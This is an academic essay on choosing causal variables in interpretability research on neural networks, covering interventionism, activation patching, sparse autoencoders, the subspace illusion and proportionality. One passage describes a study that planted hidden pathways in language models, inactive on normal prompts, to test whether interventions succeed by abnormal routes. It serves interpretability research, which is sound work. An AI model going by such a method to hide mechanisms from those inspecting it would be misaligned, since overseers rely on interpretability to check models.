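# Invariance, proportionality and the choice of variables in causal explanations of neural networks

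## Causal explanation by intervention, and the parts of a network

A causal explanation accounts for an outcome by citing what it depends on. When the outcome is the behavior of an artificial neural network, such as the language model behind ChatGPT or Claude, the candidate causes include the input and every intermediate quantity the network computes. Researchers can record any of these quantities. They can also overwrite one while the network is running and see what happens to the output, and much of what people know about how language models work internally comes from experiments of this kind.

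Such experiments succeed rather easily. A researcher who wants to know why a model refuses a harmful request may find that the refusal disappears after a change to one unit of the network, a direction in the space of its internal states, a larger set of directions, or a group of connected components. Each of these is a cause of the refusal by the usual experimental standard, but that standard gives no reason to cite one rather than another in an explanation.

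Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the field with this question in mind. They compare units mostly by practical criteria: how fine-grained a unit is, whether it belongs to the network or comes from a second model, how much computation it takes to find, and whether people can make sense of it. James Woodward, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, offers criteria that concern the causal relation itself. He developed them using examples from physics, econometrics and biology, and hardly anyone has applied the full set to neural networks.

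### Woodward's minimal condition

Philosophers call Woodward's account of causation interventionism. It treats causes and effects as variables, meaning quantities that can take at least two values, such as the pressure of a gas, whether a patient recovers, or the number that a unit in a network computes. The basic idea is that X causes Y if changing X is a way of changing Y, but this formulation is too loose. A fall in atmospheric pressure both lowers a barometer's dial and brings on a storm, so the two are correlated, but pushing the dial down does not cause a storm. Requiring that someone move the dial freely does not solve the problem, because an experimenter who watches the weather might choose to push it down just when the pressure is falling.

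What the account needs is a change of the right kind, which Woodward calls an intervention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, he lists four conditions that a process I must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y:

- I is the only cause of X while it lasts, so that X no longer responds to its usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. (Giving a patient a useless pill breaks this condition if the act of treatment itself speeds recovery.)
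- Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The weather-watching experimenter breaks this one.
- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

These conditions don't mention people, so a natural process can be an intervention if it has the right history. They do use causal terms, and Woodward accepts that his account therefore does not reduce causation to anything else. In an earlier paper, he said that testing some causal claims means assuming that others are true. This is not viciously circular, because an experimenter can know how X came to change without yet knowing whether X affects Y.

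In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) uses interventions to state a minimal condition for causation. X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention would, in B, change the value of X and thereby change the value of Y. He calls such an X a difference-maker for Y. When chance is involved, the intervention need only change the probabilities of Y's values.

The word "some" makes the condition easy to satisfy, because one pair of values of X is enough, even if no other change to X changes Y. Woodward also considers a stricter version, which requires all interventions that move X between the two values to have the same effect on Y, but he points out that it also admits claims that make poor explanations.

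If Y depends on several causes in a non-linear way, the same change in X can have a large effect in some circumstances and none in others. The size of an effect is therefore always relative to the background circumstances B. It is the difference between the values Y would take in B with X set to x and with X set to x′. For a language model, B includes the prompt, the weights that training has fixed, and every internal quantity that the experimenter leaves alone.

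### What-if questions

A claim that meets the minimal condition is true, but it may explain very little. Woodward measures how much it explains by the range of "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions it answers (what-if questions, for short).

Woodward's standard example, in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), is the electric field around a long straight wire with evenly distributed charge. A textbook derivation divides the wire into tiny segments and treats each as a point charge dq, which by Coulomb's law contributes dE = (1/4πε₀)(dq/s²) to the field at a distance s. Adding up the contributions, with their directions, gives a field of strength E = λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length and r is the distance from the wire. The derivation shows why the field has this strength and how it would differ under other conditions. Twice the charge would double the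 field, and twice the distance would halve it, but it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron. The same method covers a wire bent into a circle or a charged sphere, whose field is Q/(4πε₀r²) for a total charge Q.

For decades, philosophers have used the claim that a man fails to become pregnant because he takes birth control pills as an example of a bad explanation. A law-like regularity covers the case, since everyone who takes the pills as directed avoids pregnancy. But the man would not have become pregnant without them either, so citing the pills answers no what-if question about his condition and explains nothing. Woodward holds that answering a range of such questions is both necessary and sufficient for explanation, with no need for a law of nature.

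Above that threshold, explanations vary in depth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Lauren Ross and Woodward compare two accounts of a falling body. Galileo's law, v = gt, relates its speed to the time it has been falling. Newton's theory of gravitation is deeper because it also covers how the fall would differ if the earth had a different mass or the body started from far above the surface. An explanation can apply to more things without becoming deeper. Suppose someone explains the behavior of a neural circuit in one kind of animal and then finds the circuit in many other kinds. On the interventionist view, the explanation now has wider scope but is no better, because the discovery adds nothing about what the original circuit's behavior depends on. The same reasoning would apply to a circuit found in many language models.

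Woodward also requires an explanation to display the pattern of dependence, and this requirement bears directly on networks. Knowing something from which the pattern follows in principle is not enough. The movements of the stock market may follow from fundamental physics, but no economist would consider that an explanation of a crash. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and John Schrieffer later worked out what superconductivity depends on, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

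A language model's weights and equations are in one way like its fundamental physics. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) apply Woodward's interventionism to language models. They observe that a model could be written out in full as one giant mathematical function, but that this function would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. The comparison with physics slightly understates how useful the weights are, since anyone who has them can make a change, run the model and see the result. But each run gives only one result, and a long list of results is not yet a pattern that people can understand.

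### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of d numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers and computes a probability for every possible next token from the output of the last layer. The network uses its weights, which are numbers fixed by training, to compute its activations, which are the numbers it produces anew for each input.

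Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describe the layers in terms of a shared channel, the residual stream. At each token's position the residual stream holds one list of d numbers. Two kinds of component read from it and add their results back. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the place where the model must say who did something. Blocks of the second kind, multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each position separately. Because each component adds to the stream and nothing erases it, the state after layer ℓ is a sum (leaving aside some rescaling):

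h_ℓ = h_0 + (the outputs of all attention heads and MLP blocks up to layer ℓ),

where h_0 is the initial representation of the token. This lets a researcher take out or replace the contribution of a single component and leave the others in place.

An MLP block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. In words, it multiplies the incoming list h by a matrix of weights to get a much longer list, applies a simple non-linear function σ to each entry of that longer list, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to d numbers. A neuron, in a transformer, is one entry of the longer list, that is, one hidden unit of an MLP block. (Some writers, Mueller and colleagues among them, use the word for any single entry in any list of activations.)

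A list of d numbers can also be treated as a point in a space with d dimensions. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of the d entries, and a point's position along it is a single number, so a direction can serve as a variable just as a neuron can. A subspace is a set of directions that a researcher treats together as one variable. The individual entries of the residual stream have no special role in the computation, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have the same network. This is a good reason to think in directions there rather than single entries. Individual neurons inside an MLP block do have a special role, because the function σ acts on each hidden unit separately.

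### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons would be the obvious variables to cite if each responded to one recognizable thing. Ideally, a neuron would be active only on the word "blue", for example, and manipulating it would push the output toward or away from talk of blue things. Researchers found some neurons with clear roles in earlier networks, such as neurons for quotation marks or line lengths. They also found many polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things.

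The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents many more features of its input than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could give each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions and tolerate a little interference. Any one neuron would then help represent many features, which would explain why a neuron studied alone seems to respond to a jumble of them.

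This remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and recent findings that the wide hidden layer of an MLP block is easier to interpret than researchers had assumed.

If the hypothesis is right, the natural units are directions that nobody knows in advance. Researchers can look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained on a large collection of activations from one place in the first. For each activation h, it computes a long list of coefficients α₁, α₂, …, nearly all of them zero, and approximates h as a sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, in which each φ is a fixed direction. Training favors accurate approximations with few non-zero coefficients. A direction and its coefficient together make up a learned feature, and the coefficient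 measures how strongly the feature is present on a given input. Researchers have extracted millions of features from single models, and many respond to one recognizable subject far more cleanly than neurons do.

That training does not take into account what the first network does with its activations. Mueller and colleagues therefore class sparse autoencoders as a correlational method, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may have no causal role. A learned feature is a candidate variable that researchers still have to test by intervention.

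Researchers also combine units into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that reproduces most of the network's performance on some task. Its nodes may be attention heads and MLP blocks, or learned features.

### Two interventions on one prompt

Testing a causal explanation of a network requires intervention, because the network can contain information that it does not use. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover some fact about the input from a layer's activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. This might be possible with good enough equipment, but it would not show that the pond uses the word.

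If a model continues the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the explanandum, the thing to explain, is why it answers "Paris" rather than another capital. One way to measure this output is by the probability that the model gives to "Paris".

An ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher runs the model on the prompt and replaces the component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input. The rest of the model computes as usual. If the probability of "Paris" falls from, say, 0.9 to 0.3, the component made a difference of 0.6. Mueller and colleagues write this quantity, the indirect effect, as m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)), where m is the measure, x the prompt, z₁ the component's natural value and z₂ the value that replaces it. The word "do" marks a value that the experimenter has set rather than merely observed.

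In an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, the researcher replaces a component's activation with one from a chosen second prompt. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Poland is", saves the component's activation, and inserts it at the same place during the run on France. If the output is now "Warsaw", the component carries something that determines which country's capital the model outputs. This result is more informative than the ablation, which shows only that "Paris" depends on the component somehow. Repeating the exchange with Japan, Peru and Kenya would let the researcher answer several what-if questions, and the answers might form a pattern.

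Either technique comes close to the ideal that the four conditions describe. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work on causal models underlies much of this research, characterizes an intervention as replacing the equation that normally governs a variable with a constant and leaving all other equations unchanged. Researchers can do exactly this on a computer, but few experimenters in biology or economics can do it as easily.

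Now apply the techniques to different units. The researcher can overwrite one neuron at the position of the word "France". Or change the coefficient of one learned feature, by adding the right multiple of its direction to the residual stream. Or take a subspace of the residual stream and exchange only the part of the activation that lies within it, keeping the rest from the run on France. Or exchange the outputs of every component in a circuit at once. Suppose that the probability of "Paris" moves each time. Then the neuron, the feature, the subspace and the circuit all meet the minimal condition, and so does the word "France" in the prompt. Since the output is a set of probabilities that can shift by tiny amounts, a great many other neurons probably meet it too. (Whether a subspace and a smaller one inside it can count as two variables at all is a further problem.)

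A failure to find an effect is harder to interpret. Two routes from X to Y can cancel, so that no intervention on X alone changes Y even though X acts on Y directly. Similarly, switching off one group of genes may leave a trait intact because a second group, normally inactive, takes over. Geneticists therefore hold the second group inactive while they vary the first. In transformers, later components can compensate for one that a researcher has disabled, which is called the hydra effect, so an ablation that changes nothing may still have disabled a real cause.

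Positive results also have limits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss refusal as an example. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, the experiment supports the claim that intervening on those activations changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will persist when someone tries a new way of tricking the model. They recommend that researchers state exactly which quantity a study estimates and which rival hypotheses its evidence does not rule out.

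That is sound advice about evidence, but it would not settle which cause to cite. If every experiment succeeded and left no doubt about its results, the claims about the neuron, the feature, the subspace and the circuit would all be true, so choosing among them would require a standard other than truth.

### Four further criteria

Woodward's standards apply to claims that have already passed the minimal test. Invariance concerns whether the relation between cause and effect continues to hold when interventions set the cause to new values. For example, a spring's pull stays proportional to its extension until it is stretched too far. Woodward ties invariance to explanation in the 1997 paper. The other standards come from his work on biology, and *Causation in Biology* (Woodward 2009) treats them together. Stability concerns whether the relation continues to hold when background conditions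 change, as smoking causes lung cancer in people with all sorts of diets. Proportionality concerns, roughly, whether a claim shows all the ways the effect depends on its cause without implying any dependence that doesn't exist. Specificity can mean either that a cause gives fine control over its effect, as a dial does more than an on-off switch, or that it has effects of only one kind.

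## Which parts of a network can serve as causal variables

The neuron, the feature, the subspace and the circuit all passed the minimal test, but using that test means assuming that each is a suitable variable, and not everything that can be computed from a network's activations is suitable. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, argues that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and that researchers who use different variables will often reach different conclusions about what causes what in the same system. He argues that the choice depends on a broad goal, such as explaining rather than merely predicting, but that once someone adopts the goal, the system determines which variables serve it, so causation is not a matter of taste.

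### Distinct variables

The variables in a causal model should be distinct, meaning that logic and the variables' definitions allow every combination of their values. Smoking and drinking are distinct even if nearly everyone who does one does the other, but a person's height in inches and height in centimeters are not.

Woodward discusses a switch that sends a train down either the left-hand or the right-hand track, both of which lead to the same station. Suppose the train goes right. A researcher could use two variables, RH for whether the train is on the right-hand track and LH for whether it is on the left-hand track. Holding LH at "no" and changing RH to "no" puts the train on neither track, so it never arrives, and RH counts as a cause of its arrival. If the researcher instead uses one variable for the position of the switch, the arrival does not depend on it, because the train gets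 there either way. If the train must take one track or the other, RH and LH cannot both be "yes" or both be "no", so the requirement that variables can be set independently favors the single variable.

Two neurons in the same layer of a network are distinct, because a researcher can set them to any pair of values. Neurons in different layers are also distinct, because an intervention can override the earlier neuron's normal effect on the later one. A learned feature is not distinct from the neurons it is computed from. The neurons' values determine the feature's value, so nobody can change the feature while holding all the neurons fixed. The same is true of a subspace and a smaller subspace inside it, and of a circuit and its attention heads.

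A causal model whose variables are neurons and one whose variables are features are therefore alternative descriptions of the same layer. It would be a mistake to put both sets of variables in one graph and ask which is the real cause of the network's refusal, just as it would be a mistake to treat a man's whole weight and the weights of his two halves as rival causes of a chair breaking.

It would also make trouble for the definition of an intervention, which must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses its target. Any change to the feature changes neurons that affect the outcome, so taken literally the definition would rule out intervening on features at all. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, points out that the definition assumes that no two variables in the model have a logical or other non-causal relation. Woodward has amended it for graphs that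 contain both a variable and its lower-level basis, so that the route through the basis no longer counts as a bypass. On the amended definition both descriptions can be true, but they are still not rivals. (Neither philosopher discusses learned features. The verdict follows from applying the requirement to them.)

Learned features are also not fully distinct from one another. If a sparse autoencoder computes 16,000 coefficients from 1,000 activations, almost all combinations of those coefficients can never occur. This matters little when a researcher changes one feature, because the feature directions are nearly perpendicular. Adding c times φ₁ shifts the reading along φ₂ by c(φ₁·φ₂), which is small. But these shifts can add up when a researcher changes hundreds of features together.

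### Ambiguous interventions

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described a different defect in 2004. Total cholesterol is the sum of two main components, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In Dong's version, a trial uses diet to keep one group of patients at a high total and another at a medium total, and the medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. This result does not show how a medium total affects the heart, because a person can have a medium total with medium levels of both components or with high LDL and low HDL, which is much worse. The same problem would arise in a trial with no confounding and no random error.

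Total cholesterol is easy to measure and has precise values, but there are several ways to set it to "medium", and they have different effects. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. As Dong stresses, a manipulation is ambiguous only relative to an effect, so total cholesterol might be a good variable for studying some other outcome. When it is acceptable to combine several causes into one variable is a question about proportionality.

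"Switching off" a component of a network is ambiguous because the component's output is a list of numbers, and the instruction does not specify what to replace them with. For example, a component might add about 10 to the score of the right answer on every prompt, give or take 1 depending on the prompt. Replacing its output with zero lowers the score by about 10, which makes the component look vital, but replacing it with its average changes the score by at most 1, which makes the component look dispensable.

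Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such choices matter for circuits. Their main example is a circuit in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary". To test whether a circuit does the work, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the model's preference for the right name survives:

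faithfulness = 100 × (score of right name − score of wrong name, after ablation) / (the same difference in the intact model).

The result depends heavily on what the researchers substitute for the ablated activations. Zero is an arbitrary value that may be far from anything the component normally produces, and random noise has a similar drawback. An average over many prompts, or an activation from one other prompt, keeps the model closer to its usual states. Either one removes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and leaves what they share, such as all being English sentences about two people.

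A researcher can also choose whether to ablate whole components or only particular connections between them, and whether to do so at all positions in the text or only some. Results also depend on whether the researcher removes information from a normal run or restores it to a run on a different prompt. If the researcher inserts the circuit's normal activations into a run on another prompt, the information can pass through components outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit prevents this. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They concluded that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researcher's choices, and that the choice of ablation helps determine what task the circuit has to perform.

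Joshi and colleagues make the corresponding point about causal claims, that ablating a circuit shows an effect only for the ablation the researcher chose. But I think the remedy is fairly simple.

A component's full output is a good variable, but the two-valued variable "on or off" is ambiguous because "off" could mean replacing that output with zero, its average, or its activation on another prompt. A claim that names the replacement value avoids this ambiguity. If all these replacements have the same effect on a given network output, "off" is clear enough for that output.

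### Gerrymandered variables

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. It is hard to say what is wrong with this odd category, since a speaker who grew up with "grue" could define "green" in an equally roundabout way. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) raises the same problem for causes. It builds on Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, which showed that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe one causal system equally well. Eberhardt extends this result to linear systems in general, and asks how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simplicity, can help in choosing between the sets.

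A small example shows the difficulty. Let x₁ cause x₂ by the equation x₂ = x₁ + noise. Now describe the same system by the sum y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the difference y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Some algebra gives

y₁ = y₂ + noise and y₂ = −⅓y₁ + noise,

so a single arrow has become a loop in which each variable affects the other. Someone who thinks in terms of the x's will object that setting y₁ while holding y₂ still is a clumsy intervention, because it moves both x₁ and x₂. But setting x₁ while holding x₂ still moves both y's. Simplicity favors the x's here, though other systems are simpler when described by sums and differences.

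In most sciences, people can measure and manipulate only some quantities, which narrows the choice of variables. Woodward considers this a legitimate reason to prefer those quantities. This criterion helps much less with a neural network, where a researcher can set the activation along any direction in the residual stream as easily as along any other.

Gerrymandered variables can even undermine the definition of an intervention. Hoffmann-Kolss (2023), in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, considers a researcher who wants to know whether headaches cause rashes and intervenes on headaches by giving a painkiller to a patient who is allergic to apples. Suppose a variable Z has the value 1 if the patient eats apples or does not take the painkiller, and 0 otherwise. If she has taken the painkiller and then eats an apple, Z changes from 0 to 1 and she gets a rash, so Z is a cause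 of rashes. But Z is correlated with taking the painkiller because of how Z is defined, and an intervention must not be correlated with other causes of the effect. Giving the painkiller therefore does not qualify as an intervention. Anyone can construct such a Z for any intervention, so no intervention would qualify and nothing would count as a cause.

Banning every variable with an "or" in its definition would go too far, since "eats apples or apple products" is harmless. Hoffmann-Kolss proposes to exclude only variables that join causal powers that are too disparate. This seems sensible, but it requires knowing something about the powers beforehand, so interventions alone do not determine which variables are acceptable. A sensible researcher would not use Z, but a computer program that searches through all the directions in a network for one with a strong effect will accept any mixture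 that has such an effect.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such a mixture can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output y. Its three hidden units have the values h = (x, 0, x), and it computes y = 2h₂ + h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no influence on y, so they call it disconnected. The unit h₂ would influence y if it ever changed, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant. The input reaches the output through h₃.

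Now take the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes the disconnected unit with the dormant one, and patch along it from a run on another input, x′, leaving everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The hidden state becomes

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, for instance, the state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output from 1 to 5. This is exactly what happens if one patches h₃, the unit that really carries the number. The disconnected unit supplies the information about which input to copy, the dormant unit supplies the influence on the output, and neither could have done this alone.

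Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2, using the task with the two names. Earlier work had traced how information about the order of the names passes from one group of attention heads to another, and had found no significant role for the MLP block in layer 8, which lies between them. They nevertheless found a direction inside that block that shifted the model toward the wrong name when patched. (They found it by training, with a method called distributed alignment search.) They measured the shift as a share of the model's original preference for the right name, so that 100% would wipe out the preference and anything higher would reverse it. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream just after layer 8:

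| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three figures are similar. In the MLP block, removing the part of the direction that cannot affect anything downstream eliminates most of the effect, and patching the entire block slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name. The block has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected in this way. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

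They also found misleading directions for factual recall, which could make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This may explain why editing a fact by changing a model's weights works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these results as discoveries about representations spread over many units, and argue that the test meant to expose illusions also rules out good explanations. They apply the test to h₃ in the copying network, the model case of a genuine variable. The only direction that affects the output is (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃ along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching this part alone from 5 into 1 moves the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so h₃ fails the test.

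However, this figure depends on Wu and colleagues' convention of leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the usual formula for patching requires, the output reaches 5 and h₃ passes the test. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) then passes too, because its relevant part also lies along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than h₃ keeps. Wu and colleagues are therefore right at least that the test cannot pick out the misleading direction in the copying network, with or without rescaling.

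They also point out that one can read the copying network as computing x − x + x, with two copies of the input that cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept something close to this, noting that rotating the hidden layer makes (1, 1, 0) take the role of h₃, so the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" are artificial in this network. This is a simple example of Eberhardt's problem. Makelov and colleagues think the labels mean more in GPT-2, because a similar redescription would have to mix the activations of an MLP block with those of the residual stream, which are different parts of the model.

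Wu and colleagues observe that patching the trained direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the percentage shift can mislead, because a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a shift of about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of about half is still a lot for a single component, because three such components would reliably change the answer. For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return one particular answer.

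Their criticism of the factual experiment seems fair. But the low success rate in GPT-2 does not explain why the effect depends so much on a disconnected part, or why random weights do as well. Both sides agree that the patch changes the output, which makes the direction a cause under Woodward's minimal condition. That change does not establish that the network uses the direction when it completes an ordinary sentence.

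### States the network never enters

In normal use, the copying network's hidden state always has the form (x, 0, x). The patch that produces the illusion breaks this form by creating (3, 2, 1), but patching h₃ also breaks it, by creating (1, 0, 5), so the unusual state can't by itself explain the illusion. In (1, 0, 5) the only mismatch is in h₁, which affects nothing, while in (3, 2, 1) the normally dormant unit is active.

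*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) makes this distinction in general terms. It calls a departure from normal states harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behavior in ways the experiment does not detect. Departures are nearly unavoidable. Suppose the normal states of two units fill a disk of radius r around the origin. Both (r, 0) and (0, r) are normal, but patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disk. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the normal region for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

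Any two neurons are distinct in Woodward's sense, but a network's normal states usually include only some of the combinations of values that a researcher can create. Grant and colleagues tested three common intervention methods and found that each caused departures from normal states. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they could reduce these departures without loss of accuracy by penalizing them while training the directions to patch. They emphasize that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. A researcher who only wants to control a model may not care if the intervention works by an unusual route, but one who wants to explain the model's ordinary behavior should.

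In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeed through the model's normal mechanism and which succeed through an unusual route. To measure how often the unusual route is responsible, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model out of its normal range. By switching them off, the researchers could tell which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

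Liu and Chen found that the distance between a patched state and its nearest normal neighbors is a poor indicator of whether a success relied on a planted pathway. On prompts where the model had to choose "he" or "she", the patched states in such successes tended to be closer to normal states than those in genuine successes. Training the directions increased the reliance on planted pathways. When the pathways produced visibly abnormal activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the trained directions' successes on this task depended mostly on the pathways. Penalizing abnormal activity later in the network cut that share to under 5% in GPT-2, the only model in which they tried it.

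A better test is to force later neurons back into the range they have in normal runs with the same output, and measure how much of the model's decision disappears. This worked well except when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only their combination was abnormal. In models without planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions. It flagged about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, when the researchers barred training from using the most obvious directions. They regard these flagged cases only as candidates.

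The low rate is only partly reassuring. The test caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases with visibly abnormal neurons, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination was abnormal. In addition, Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already expected fewer illusions, so the experiments don't show how common misleading directions are inside MLP blocks.

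## Proportionality: how much detail a cause should carry

Proportionality is a criterion for choosing how finely to describe a cause. Suppose a direction in a network's activations has passed every test for unusual routes, so the network does use it. An explanation could still cite the exact activation, a range of activations, or only whether the activation is above some threshold, and all three can be causes by Woodward's minimal condition.

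### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in a 1992 paper on how mental states can cause anything. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at anything red and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that the target's red color caused the peck than that its scarlet color did, because "scarlet" doesn't indicate that Sophie would have pecked at crimson too. Saying that the target's having a color caused the peck would be too broad, since she ignores blue.

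Yablo's definition uses a pair of technical terms. Red is a determinable of scarlet, and scarlet is a determinate of red, because being scarlet is one specific way of being red. A property C is proportional to an effect E if it passes two tests:

- Take any determinable of C. If the target had had that broader property but not C, E would not have occurred.
- Take any determinate of C. If the target had had C but not that narrower property, E would have occurred anyway.

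Only "red" passes both tests. "Scarlet" fails the test for determinables, because Sophie would still have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. "Colored" fails the test for determinates, because she would not have pecked at a target of another color.

### Omission and falsity

Woodward restates the example in terms of variables. The claim about red is naturally read as using a variable with the values "red" and "not red", and the claim about scarlet as using one with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet". Both claims pass his minimal condition, since changing the scarlet target to a blue one stops the pecking. He then distinguishes two faults in causal claims, asserting a dependence that does not exist (falsity) and leaving out one that does (omission). The claim that any colored target makes Sophie peck is false. The claim about scarlet is true, in Woodward's view, but it omits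 the fact that other shades of red also make her peck.

This verdict depends on the minimal condition being lenient. Under the stricter version, the claim about scarlet is false because "not scarlet" is ambiguous, as a medium level of total cholesterol is. A blue target stops the pecking, but a crimson one does not. Woodward considers both versions defensible, but he thinks other examples show that a badly proportioned claim can still be true.

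Everyday examples support him. *Are causes ever too strong* describes Reyna, who was born in an English hospital but received a Danish passport because her mother was born in Copenhagen. She would have received it if her mother had been born in any other Danish town, yet nobody would call the explanation false. Similarly, Socrates died because he drank hemlock, although other poisons would have killed him.

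Woodward also argues that an explanation can leave out more or less of a pattern, whereas truth does not come in degrees. In a 2021 blog post, *Proportionality*, he therefore says that claims can be more or less proportional. David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, compare proportionality to a warning against lossy compression. On this reading, a coarse description of the cause is fine if it omits nothing relevant to the effect.

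Thomas Bontly attributes the preference for "red" to how people use language, not to the causal relation itself. If so, a researcher could use proportionality to decide how to word a finding but not which variable to use. Woodward can reply that how much of a pattern a claim displays depends on the claim and the system it describes. The colors that make Sophie peck don't depend on people's interests, although those interests determine which effect people want explained.

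### Proportionality as a condition for causation

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, go further and build proportionality into causation. On their account, F makes a difference to G only if, in all relevantly similar situations, G is present when F is present and absent when F is absent. They imagine a drug that comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg and cures patients at 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking more than 50 mg did not, because 100 mg cures nobody, and taking exactly 150 mg did not, because 200 mg would also have worked.

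List and Menzies aim to answer the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued that if a brain state is enough to produce an action, the intention that rests on that brain state cannot also be a cause of the action. They discuss recordings from the brains of monkeys that intend to reach for fruit. Many different patterns of neural firing can realize the same intention. If a monkey would have reached for the fruit under any of these patterns, the particular pattern is too specific to be the cause, and the intention is the cause instead.

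This answers Kim, but it makes false a claim most people would accept, that 150 mg of the drug cured the patient. Ezra Rubenstein's survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that the account also has trouble with backups. In one example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, but Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. The window would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw did not make the difference. Similarly, an attention head would not make the difference if a later head would take over its work. Interventionists usually handle such cases as geneticists do, by holding the backup inactive.

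The requirement would reject many reasonable claims about neural networks. Suppose a researcher inserts a saved activation, a list of several thousand numbers, and the model answers "Warsaw" instead of "Paris". Countless slightly different lists would have produced the same answer, so on List and Menzies's account that exact activation did not cause it. It seems better to say that the activation did cause the answer, but that describing the whole range of activations with this effect would explain more.

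### A variable with only two colors

Woodward's 2010 formulation of proportionality, (P), appeared in the journal version of *Causation in Biology*. Under (P), changes in the cause should "line up" with changes in the effect.

 More exactly, Woodward asks for a pattern of dependence that meets two conditions as nearly as possible:

- (a) The claim gives accurate information about when the effect would take each of its alternative states.
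- (b) It gives only that information, so the cause has no alternative states that leave the effect unchanged.

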